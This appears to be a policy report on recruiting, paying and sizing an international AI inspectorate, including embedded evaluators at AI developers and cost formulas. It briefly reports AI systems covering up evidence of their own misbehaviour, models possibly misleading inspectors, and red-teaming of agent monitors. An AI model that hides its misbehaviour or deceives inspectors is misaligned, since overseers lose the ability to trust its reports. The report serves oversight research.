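| Job | Main tasks | Where such people work now |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre or chip engineer | Identify chips, check meters and cables | Cloud companies, data-centre operators, chipmakers |
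| Training specialist | Reconstruct a training run from its records, re-run samples | A few frontier developers, mostly American or Chinese |
| Model evaluator | Test what a model can do and how it behaves | Developers, national AI institutes, non-profit evaluators |
| Security specialist | Look for tampering, protect what inspectors collect | Security firms, intelligence agencies, developers |
| Records analyst | Compare chip purchases, electricity use and declared jobs | Accounting firms, customs services, older inspectorates |
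| Interviewer | Question staff and compare their accounts | Police forces, safety regulators, arms control bodies |

Security specialists pose a separate problem. Many of the best ones learned their trade in intelligence services, and after UNSCOM any inspected state would be suspicious of them. Interviewers and records analysts are easier to find, but they would probably need months of work alongside engineers before they could recognise an evasive technical answer.

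The older inspectorates had an easier time recruiting because, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, they recruit from fields in which people have few private-sector alternatives. Model evaluators are the only scarce AI specialists with several employers outside the developers, so the way those employers recruit is the best evidence of how an inspectorate might.

### National institutes as employers

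Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department, tests leading models before their release. In a 2026 advertisement for a director, AISI said it had more than 100 technical staff and called them the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about the same number of inspectors to cover the whole world.

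AISI also hires people who are not established researchers. Another of its advertisements, *Software Engineer*, invites applicants at every level from junior upwards, offers mentoring and mentions colleagues who used to work for AI developers. *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* stresses direct lines to the Prime Minister's office and work with frontier developers. An inspectorate could offer similar attractions, since some engineers will accept lower pay for influence and access to models they would not otherwise see. AISI also funds research elsewhere through its Alignment Project, which has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams, an average of up to about £450,000 each. This funding helps train specialists who do not work for a developer.

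The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and gave it a new mission in 2025. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that Chris Fall was about to become its new director. A government can change its own institute's purpose and leadership at any time, so an inspectorate that borrowed CAISI's staff could lose them after an election.

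The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies under the EU's AI law. It too relies on outsiders for some of its expertise. METR, an American non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, has a contract to advise the office on how to assess that risk.

Japan, South Korea and Singapore set up AI safety institutes in 2024. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities and research institutes. An inspectorate that wanted Chinese evaluators would therefore have to negotiate with several employers, most of them close to the state.

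### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The arrangements that followed are the closest thing yet to resident AI inspectors.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

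In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI names the four groups it chose: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, continuing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
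| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| Company's control over publication | Can redact set categories, but cannot veto a report | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions, and bars results on models it uses only internally |

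METR studies misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers, and sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they train, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) makes the same comparison.

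Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, because OpenAI narrowed the pilot. A treaty would have to specify in advance what inspectors may see, since inspectors who depend on a company's goodwill for documents have a reason not to offend the company.

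Every member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Its right to refuse people resembles designation, except that the grounds for refusal are stated.

### What evaluators may publish

METR's first report from inside Anthropic shows how much a company can remove from a report without blocking its publication. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

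METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe how much they depended on the redacted evidence, but readers can check only part of the reasoning.

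For that assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. The terms it announced in October limit redactions to categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These are improvements, but an inspector might need information about architecture as evidence of what a company trained.

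How much a company hides seems to depend on what is being investigated. In a pilot in early 2026, METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted almost nothing that mattered to its conclusions. The pilot examined whether the agents were dangerous, while a later assessment covered how fast a company was progressing, which its competitors would like to know. An inspectorate checking limits on training would mostly ask for commercially sensitive information like this.

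A British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic in November about METR's report. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify (White 2026). A state that had given up a training run under a treaty would be unlikely to accept that answer about a rival. As a partial remedy, Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under an AI agreement, a few experts with security clearance from each member state could read the unredacted findings in a secure room.

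Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm. This rule prevents a careless remark from becoming a public accusation, but it would be more damaging in an inspection, because interviews are most useful when an employee contradicts the company. Inspectors would need to be able to include such testimony in a confidential report without the company's confirmation.

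OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, which is one of seven principles that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is reasonable for a security weakness that a thief could exploit, but it would be a poor rule for a breach of a training limit, because the developer could use the delay to delete the evidence.

### Who pays the evaluators

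METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It has little need of such money, since METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, not far below the OPCW's annual budget. Its donors include AISI, so one government body already supports evaluators it does not employ. Developers still give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they charge for using their models. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI pays for its computing and supplies its devices. These gifts are less troubling than salaries, though an evaluator that lost them would have to find the money elsewhere or do less.

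In its other main arrangement, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture to attack its newest models in search of weaknesses and to test its safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Together that is at least $400 million a year, close to the IAEA's regular budget, though evaluators' pay is presumably only part of it. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, so it has business to lose both as a contractor and as a customer. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government money would be better, and that it was paying directly because neither yet existed.

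Social ties, as well as money, can make evaluators dependent on AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, partly because some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR has acknowledged. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

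A treaty could solve the problem of access by giving inspectors a right of entry. More money could add staff, though this might be slow. If all six researchers at Anthropic are among the 27 technical staff METR lists on its website, a single developer occupies more than a fifth of that group. Even one person can do useful work, however. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

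The friendships would continue under a treaty, because the inspectorate would hire from the same circles. It could ask people not to inspect companies where they have close ties, and still assign them to others. Suppose there are five developers and the inspectorate has 30 training specialists, each with close ties to two developers. If the ties are spread evenly, 18 specialists could inspect each company. But if 25 of the 30 have ties to the same large developer, only five could inspect it. The inspectorate should therefore check where recruits' friends and former colleagues work before hiring them, while it can still correct an imbalance.

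### The pay gap

The UN system sets professional pay by the Noblemaire principle, which holds that international bodies should pay enough to attract citizens of every member state, including the one with the best-paid civil service. In practice, the UN compares its pay with that of the US federal government. That works for lawyers and diplomats, but it ties AI inspectors' pay to US government salaries when their competing offers come from companies.

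Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that senior engineers at frontier developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. They cite no source for either range, but the inspectors' range can be checked against published salaries.

| Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| IAEA or OPCW inspector (estimate) | $80,000–130,000 |
| Technical programme manager at AISI | £85,000–135,000 |
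| Director of verification at the OPCW | about $191,000 |
| Senior engineer at a frontier developer (estimate) | $500,000–3 million |

OPCW's *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)* estimates the director's pay at $15,952 a month. P-4 inspectors are three grades lower, so a ceiling of $130,000 a year is plausible. AISI pays its programme managers about $110,000 to $175,000 before tax, at $1.30 to the pound. The upper range, for developers, is harder to check and probably includes shares, whose value can fall.

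Before tax, an engineer would earn between four and 38 times as much as an inspector. Tax narrows the gap because international officials usually pay no national income tax on their salaries. An engineer at the bottom of the range who pays 40% in tax keeps $300,000, a little over twice what the best-paid inspector receives. An inspectorate might persuade some engineers to accept that pay cut, but it has little chance of matching an offer of $3 million. The OPCW had to reopen even its director's post to attract more candidates.

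### Five ways to recruit despite the gap

The most direct remedy is a special pay rate for the scarcest jobs. Paying 30 training specialists €500,000 each would cost €15 million a year, or 15% of the €100 million budget used earlier, compared with €3.6 million at €120,000 each. The difference seems affordable, but these specialists would earn far more than their managers, and governments that dislike paying their dues would object. A highly paid inspector also has more to lose if the inspectorate doesn't renew the contract, so a panel should decide on renewals without knowing which governments the inspector's findings had annoyed.

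A good salary does not remove the conflict of interest that comes from owning shares in a developer. An inspector who still owned $2 million of shares would lose $100,000 if a critical report reduced the share price by 5%. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. An inspectorate would need a broader ban that also covers rival developers, because a finding against one company can raise the value of its competitors. Recruits should sell their shares before they start, or hand them to a trustee if they cannot sell.

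Short fellowships would suit people who want to help without leaving the industry for good. A year is probably too short. On the earlier assumption that a new specialist does 30% of a full year's work in the first year and 100% in the second, a two-year fellow would average 65% for the same annual salary. Fellows with a job waiting at a developer would also have much the same divided loyalties as people on loan from it. A national institute could guarantee them a job instead, which would also help those who had made enemies in the industry.

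Developers could lend staff quickly, but those staff could hardly inspect their employer or its competitors. They would be more useful building tests and teaching inspectors, for example by faking the records of a training run in a practice data centre to see whether trainees notice. But they would then know which tricks the inspectorate had learned to catch, so the inspectorate's own staff should design the final checks.

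Cooling-off periods restrict where specialists can work after they leave the inspectorate. If the 30 specialists each serve five years, about six will leave every year. Barring them from working for frontier developers for a year, and paying each of them €500,000 for that year, would cost about €3 million annually. A second year would double the cost and leave them further behind in a field that changes quickly, which might put off the best applicants. One year would protect the secrets that go out of date fastest, and specialists who had seen a developer's longer-term plans could wait longer.

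OpenAI's terms for evaluators also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but rules for individuals do not cover the sale of an evaluation company. According to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. An inspectorate that used private contractors would have to bar developers from buying them during the contract and for some time afterwards.

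National institutes could supply a reserve of specialists, much like UNMOVIC's roster. If six institutes each promised five specialists for six months a year, the inspectorate would have 15 at any time. The specialists would keep their skills current by testing new models between inspections, and they would not return to a company under inspection. However, their governments would still employ them, and several of those governments are American allies. The reserve would therefore need people from institutes on both sides and from countries close to neither, and the inspectorate should put them on its own contracts during missions.

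These measures work best together. Special pay for a small permanent core staff seems the most important, because someone independent has to check the work of fellows, borrowed experts and contractors.

### How much AI could do

AI tools could reduce the number of people an inspectorate needs, particularly to translate documents, read code and compare records. METR used most of its free tokens at Anthropic to analyse data. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. If developers gain that much from AI, inspectors without it will soon be unable to keep up with the records they receive.

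Neither government would easily trust its rival's models with this work. If a model's weights were public, the inspectorate could run its own copy without sending anything to the developer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released one such model, V4, in April and estimated that it was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer. V4 may be good enough for auditing records. But public weights don't reveal whether a model was trained to ignore certain evidence, so a Chinese model alone would not satisfy Washington.

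The inspectorate could run an American and a Chinese model on isolated machines and have people check every record that either one flags. Suppose a developer submits 1,000 records of training jobs, ten of them false, and each model flags 80% of the false records and 5% of the true ones.

| | False records flagged, out of 10 | Honest records flagged, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| One honest model | 8 | about 50 |
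| Two honest models with independent errors | 9.6 | about 97 |
| One honest model and one that flags nothing | 8 | about 50 |

With two models, specialists would examine about 106 records instead of 1,000. A dishonest model could not cancel the other's warnings, and if it flooded the specialists with false alarms, they would soon notice. But models trained on similar data may miss the same forgeries, in which case the second adds little. METR also warned in October that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, so a model might mislead inspectors even if no government had told it to.

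Specialists should therefore also check a random sample of the records that neither model flagged. Examining 100 of the remaining records, which number about 894, would rarely uncover a single remaining forgery, but would have a good chance of revealing the problem if both models had missed dozens. This work needs the same scarce people who can reconstruct a training run by hand. AI could let each of them cover many more sites, but the inspectorate would still have to hire them before its first inspection.

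## Proposed AI inspectorates and an estimate of their size and cost

The number of staff an AI inspectorate needs depends on what governments ask it to do, and existing proposals differ widely on that. One would have inspectors approve individual training runs, while another would have the inspectorate test models for years before it inspects any data centres.

### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

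The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips at a declared site open to inspection.

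A Coalition Technical Body would receive declarations, write the inspection procedures and coordinate the checks. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would appoint the body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall them. The council acts by consensus, so neither country could dismiss the Director-General alone. China voted against removing José Bustani as head of the OPCW, so he would have kept his post under this rule. But the draft gives no grounds for a recall and no right to a hearing, and either country could block a second term.

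Consensus works much less well for challenge inspections, because the council must first agree to each one and the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. If the council agreed, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours to a team that both it and the accuser had approved. No country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own verification, based on their intelligence services. The Technical Body would have to give them everything it learned, unfiltered. This would prevent any single government from controlling the evidence, as the United States did at UNSCOM. But the Technical Body could ask for copies of any model trained under its supervision, so a French company's model might end up in both Washington and Beijing.

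American and Chinese inspectors would also have to be present at every supervised training site, and both would have to approve the run in writing before it started. The threshold for this is very low, at 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s can reach it in about a week, and renting them for that long costs less than $10,000 at a few dollars per chip-hour. Thousands of projects a year could plausibly need inspectors from both countries on site.

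### Designs based on existing institutions

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes building an International AI Agency more gradually. His paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in 2024 and published in July 2025, sets out five phases. National AI safety institutes first test frontier models and then develop their existing network. Governments agree on safeguards at international AI summits, and the agency begins monitoring whether countries apply them. The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centres only in the fifth phase. Countries that ignored the safeguards could not import advanced chips.

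This would give evaluators from different countries years to learn to work together before they had to judge a violation. But the network Belfield described had no Chinese member. A ban on importing chips would also put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of them, and less and less on China as its own chip industry grows.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes giving a network of such institutes much more power. They would oversee audits of the largest models and of their developers' information security and governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Most of these institutes are part of a government, so the American one would have to help foreign officials stop an American company.

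Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, and reject giving the job to the IAEA. Most of its monitoring would be remote, an idea they take from the nuclear test-ban organisation, which has a network of 337 facilities. The new organisation would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with any information companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, and would visit others when the data looked unusual or a member requested it.

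An anomaly in computing data would trigger a challenge inspection automatically. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states have tended not to demand these inspections when the suspect had a powerful protector. Automatic triggers would remove the veto that weakens the coalition draft. But the data would be easier to manipulate than the test-ban organisation's, because a state can falsify export records but cannot stop an underground explosion from producing seismic waves.

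| | Coalition Technical Body | Organisation modelled on the OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The US and China send their own inspectors to approve training runs; unspecified for other staff | The new organisation |
| Head | The US and China choose one and can recall them | Not specified |
| Nationality | American and Chinese at supervised runs | Not specified |
| What starts a challenge inspection | Agreement between the US and China | An anomaly in the data |
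| Who pays | Members of the Executive Council | Not specified |
| Left for later | Many monitoring methods | Staffing, trigger levels, inspectors' access |

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same database of past treaties but gives more cautious advice. It recommends that governments oversee AI developers directly at first and prepare an international inspectorate for the long term. Its percentages imply that multilateral treaties created a new body for about ten of 38 mechanisms and used an existing one for about eight, so neither approach was much more common.

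Institutional inspectors carry out nine of the 13 challenge procedures in the database, although they account for only 21% of all mechanisms. The sample is small, but states seem to want a neutral body most when one of them accuses another. National oversight would do little to settle such an accusation, because the US government would not trust a Chinese regulator's account of what a Chinese developer had done.

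### The case against an AI inspectorate

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Critics of an inspectorate doubt that governments will agree to one, that it could keep up with AI development, or that nuclear inspection is a good guide to building it.

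The critics currently have a strong political case. Scher and colleagues themselves say that the will for their agreement does not exist. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become feasible only in a crisis. That is a reason to prepare a design in advance, since negotiators in a crisis would have little time to think about who employs the inspectors.

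Another objection is that the technology moves too fast. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* says AI laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months. Under the coalition draft, the Director-General could change numerical limits at once in an emergency, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is a sensible way to update the limits, but retraining inspectors would take longer.

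The nuclear comparison is most convincing for hardware. Belfield notes that each item controlled by nuclear suppliers has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He thinks governments could focus on the five to ten biggest AI companies.

The comparison with nuclear inspection is much less convincing for knowledge of training methods. The uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, an inspectorate that started by watching clusters of 10,000 chips would have to watch clusters of about 120 chips four years later. They expect clusters of 10,000 to be fairly easy to find, but think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They therefore propose also restricting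 research into better training methods, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

Countries would also give up more by accepting limits on AI. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which shares an author with the draft, concedes that AI has a much larger market than the technologies that earlier treaties restricted. It adds that, unlike a nuclear weapon, which gives its owner an advantage, a superintelligence that nobody could control would also kill the people who built it. Governments that believe this have a powerful reason to comply.

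The tolerance for failure also differs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear-armed states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons. Scher and colleagues consider even one superintelligence unacceptable, so by their standard an inspectorate as effective as the IAEA might be inadequate.

Their research restrictions also raise civil liberties concerns. The coalition would track where researchers work, have American and Chinese officials interview them, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is riskier because it could leave as few as one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Only people who think such a system is a real prospect will find this persuasive. The interviews may also reveal less than Scher and colleagues hope, because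 officials from a researcher's own government could sit in. The draft's protection for whistleblowers, which includes asylum for them and their families, looks more useful.

Some critics prefer a different kind of institution, such as an international body that certifies national regulators and leaves them to inspect companies. This would take far fewer people but require the US and Chinese governments to trust each other's regulators. Another option is an international monopoly on the most advanced AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* suggests that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring but might require states to give up some sovereignty, and concludes that it is too early to tell which approach is most feasible. A monopoly would leave fewer lawful sites to inspect, but someone would still have to look for unlawful ones.

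### A formula for the number of inspectors

None of these objections turns on cost, but governments would want to know roughly what they were buying. The coalition draft's articles on governance and inspections give no staff numbers or budget, and neither do Andersson Sundén and colleagues. A simple formula gives a first estimate of the inspectors who travel to sites:

Inspectors = (sites × visits a year × team size × days per visit × preparation factor) ÷ working days per inspector

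The preparation factor covers work away from the site. A factor of 3 means that every day on site requires two more days to prepare for the visit, study the records and write the report.

The illustrative example below assumes 120 sites, each visited four times a year by a team of five for five days, and inspectors who work 180 days a year after leave, training and travel. It also places resident inspectors at ten developers, with four posts at each and two people sharing every post so that it is always staffed.

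| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling inspectors | 120 × 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 ÷ 180 | 200 |
| Resident inspectors | 10 × 4 × 2 | 80 |
| Support staff, two per inspector | 280 × 2 | 560 |
| All staff | 280 + 560 | 840 |
| Cost of inspectors | 280 × €300,000 | €84.0 million |
| Cost of support staff | 560 × €180,000 | €100.8 million |
| Annual cost before equipment | | €184.8 million |

This is more than twice the OPCW's budget and slightly more than the IAEA spends on verification. The cost per inspector is €660,000, compared with about €620,000 at the IAEA, so the assumed unit costs are at least plausible in combination. If the United States and China split the cost equally, as the only members of the coalition's council might, each would pay about €92 million, close to what each already owes the IAEA.

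### Replacing assumptions with real figures

Existing inspectorates provide figures for several of these assumptions. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest the same. The rows for 400 sites and for constant on-site presence are hypothetical and show what a broader agreement would need.

| Change | Inspectors | All staff | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 840 | €185 million |
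| 52 field days per inspector (IAEA average) | 311 | 932 | €205 million |
| 2.2 support staff per inspector (IAEA) | 280 | 896 | €195 million |
| Two residents per developer (US nuclear plants) | 220 | 660 | €145 million |
| Six residents per developer (METR at Anthropic) | 260 | 780 | €172 million |
| 30 residents per developer (Votkinsk) | 500 | 1,500 | €330 million |
| 11 inspection days a year per site (IAEA average) | 102 | 306 | €67 million |
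| 400 sites | 747 | 2,240 | €493 million |
| Two inspectors always on duty at each site, instead of visits | 1,088 | 3,264 | €718 million |

The preparation factor and the 180 working days have no direct source, but together they imply that each inspector spends 60 days a year in the field, close to the IAEA's average of 52. The ratio of support staff makes little difference to the estimate.

The time spent at each site matters far more. The example assumes 100 inspector-days a year for every data centre, while the IAEA averages about 11 days per facility. Many of the IAEA's sites are simple, and it spends far more time at plants that handle material in bulk. A data centre that trains frontier models is probably closer to those plants, because inspectors would have to reconstruct what its chips had done. Large data centres used only to answer users' questions might need much less time.

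Combining the IAEA's field days and support ratio with METR's six residents gives an estimate of 291 inspectors and a cost of about €202 million. With 11 inspection days per site instead of 100, the estimate falls to 85 inspectors and €59 million. An inspectorate could narrow this range by running trial inspections at a few data centres before members set its budget.

The number of sites depends on how small a cluster the agreement covers, so no inspectorate can supply it. A limit of 16 H100s would include many university and company clusters that are not considered frontier AI. The coalition draft lets the Technical Body order countries to move chips into fewer monitored facilities, while the chips' owners keep using them remotely. Reducing 400 sites to 120 this way would save about €308 million a year in staff costs, making consolidation almost as important for the budget as for security.

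### Duties that the basic formula leaves out

The coalition draft would give inspectors several tasks besides visiting sites. The estimates below assume 60 field days per inspector, as in the original example.

Approving training runs could be the largest task. If developers proposed 2,000 supervised runs a year, and one American and one Chinese inspector each spent three days on every run, the work would take 12,000 inspector-days in the field and require another 200 inspectors, as many as all the routine visits require. Raising the threshold, or approving common types of run in advance, would save more staff than almost any improvement in how inspectors work. The draft already allows the Technical Body to presume approval for activities it considers safe.

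The number of interviewers needed would depend on how many people count as relevant. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. If two interviewers spent a day with each of them every year, the inspectorate would need about 167 interviewers. A much smaller group is critical to frontier development, and one senior researcher at Amazon told an interviewer that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Interviewing 150 people would take only five interviewers, though a state planning to cheat could train less prominent staff to do the same work.

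Challenge inspections would require only about 17 more inspectors if the United States and China each received the maximum of 20 a year, with the same five-person teams for five days. But the inspectorate would have to keep some inspectors free at all times, because the host must open the site within 24 hours.

Automatic triggers could be much more expensive if they were too sensitive. With 120 sites and one check a day at each, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 44 unnecessary inspections a year and occupy 18 inspectors. A rate of 1% would produce 438 inspections and occupy about 183 inspectors. Analysts could dismiss many alarms without sending inspectors, but that would bring back the human judgement and political pressure that automatic triggers were meant to avoid.

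### What cameras and AI could save

Remote monitoring with meters and cameras would reduce the number of visits. If each site needed two visits a year instead of four, the inspectorate would need 100 fewer travelling inspectors. With two support staff per inspector, the cost would fall from €185 million to €119 million.

That probably overstates the saving, because somebody has to maintain the equipment and study the data. If all 560 support staff stayed, the cost would fall only to about €155 million, and another 50 technicians would raise it to €164 million. The IAEA's history supports the more cautious figures, since its support staff have grown much faster in number than its inspectors.

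If AI halved the two days of desk work for each day on site, the preparation factor would fall from 3 to 2, and the inspectorate would need 133 travelling inspectors instead of 200. But each of them would then spend 90 days a year in the field. The IAEA's inspectors travel for at most about 100 days a year, and at that limit the example needs at least 120 inspectors, however much desk work AI saves. Only fewer, shorter or smaller visits would reduce the number further.

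The number of specialists would fall even more slowly. If each of the 480 annual visits included one person who could reconstruct a training run, the inspectorate would need 40 such specialists, plus at least ten for the resident teams. Fifty people are only about 1% of the technical staff at the leading companies, but they would have to be willing to leave their jobs and acceptable to the states they inspect. Paying 30 of them the special rate from the earlier example would add about 6% to the total, but the same rise for all 280 inspectors would add about €106 million.

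### Equipment and the first months

The staff estimate leaves out equipment. The IAEA has spent about €200,000 on equipment for each facility it inspects. At that rate, equipment for 120 data centres would cost €24 million.

A trusted data centre for re-running training jobs could cost far more. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a thousand chips would cost $31 million and ten thousand would cost over $310 million, not including buildings and electricity. AI chips usually last only a few years, so the inspectorate would have to keep replacing them. It could save money by re-running only short samples of each job, but it might then miss a violation in the parts it skipped.

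Time could be a tighter constraint than money. The coalition draft gives countries 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared sites and register them. UNMOVIC took almost three years to train 380 people, so an AI inspectorate could hardly recruit and train 280 inspectors in four months. American and Chinese officials would have to do most of the early checks. If their governments wanted a neutral body to take over, the agreement would need to set a date for the handover.

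The inspectorate might not need some of its inspectors for long. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring built into chips is two to five years away, and that engineers could then fit it to existing chips in another one or two years if the coalition had already tracked those chips. They expect that until then, chips will need continuous on-site monitoring or will have to stay switched off. The inspectorate could hire some of its travelling staff on four-year contracts and renew the contracts only if the new hardware was late or failed its tests.
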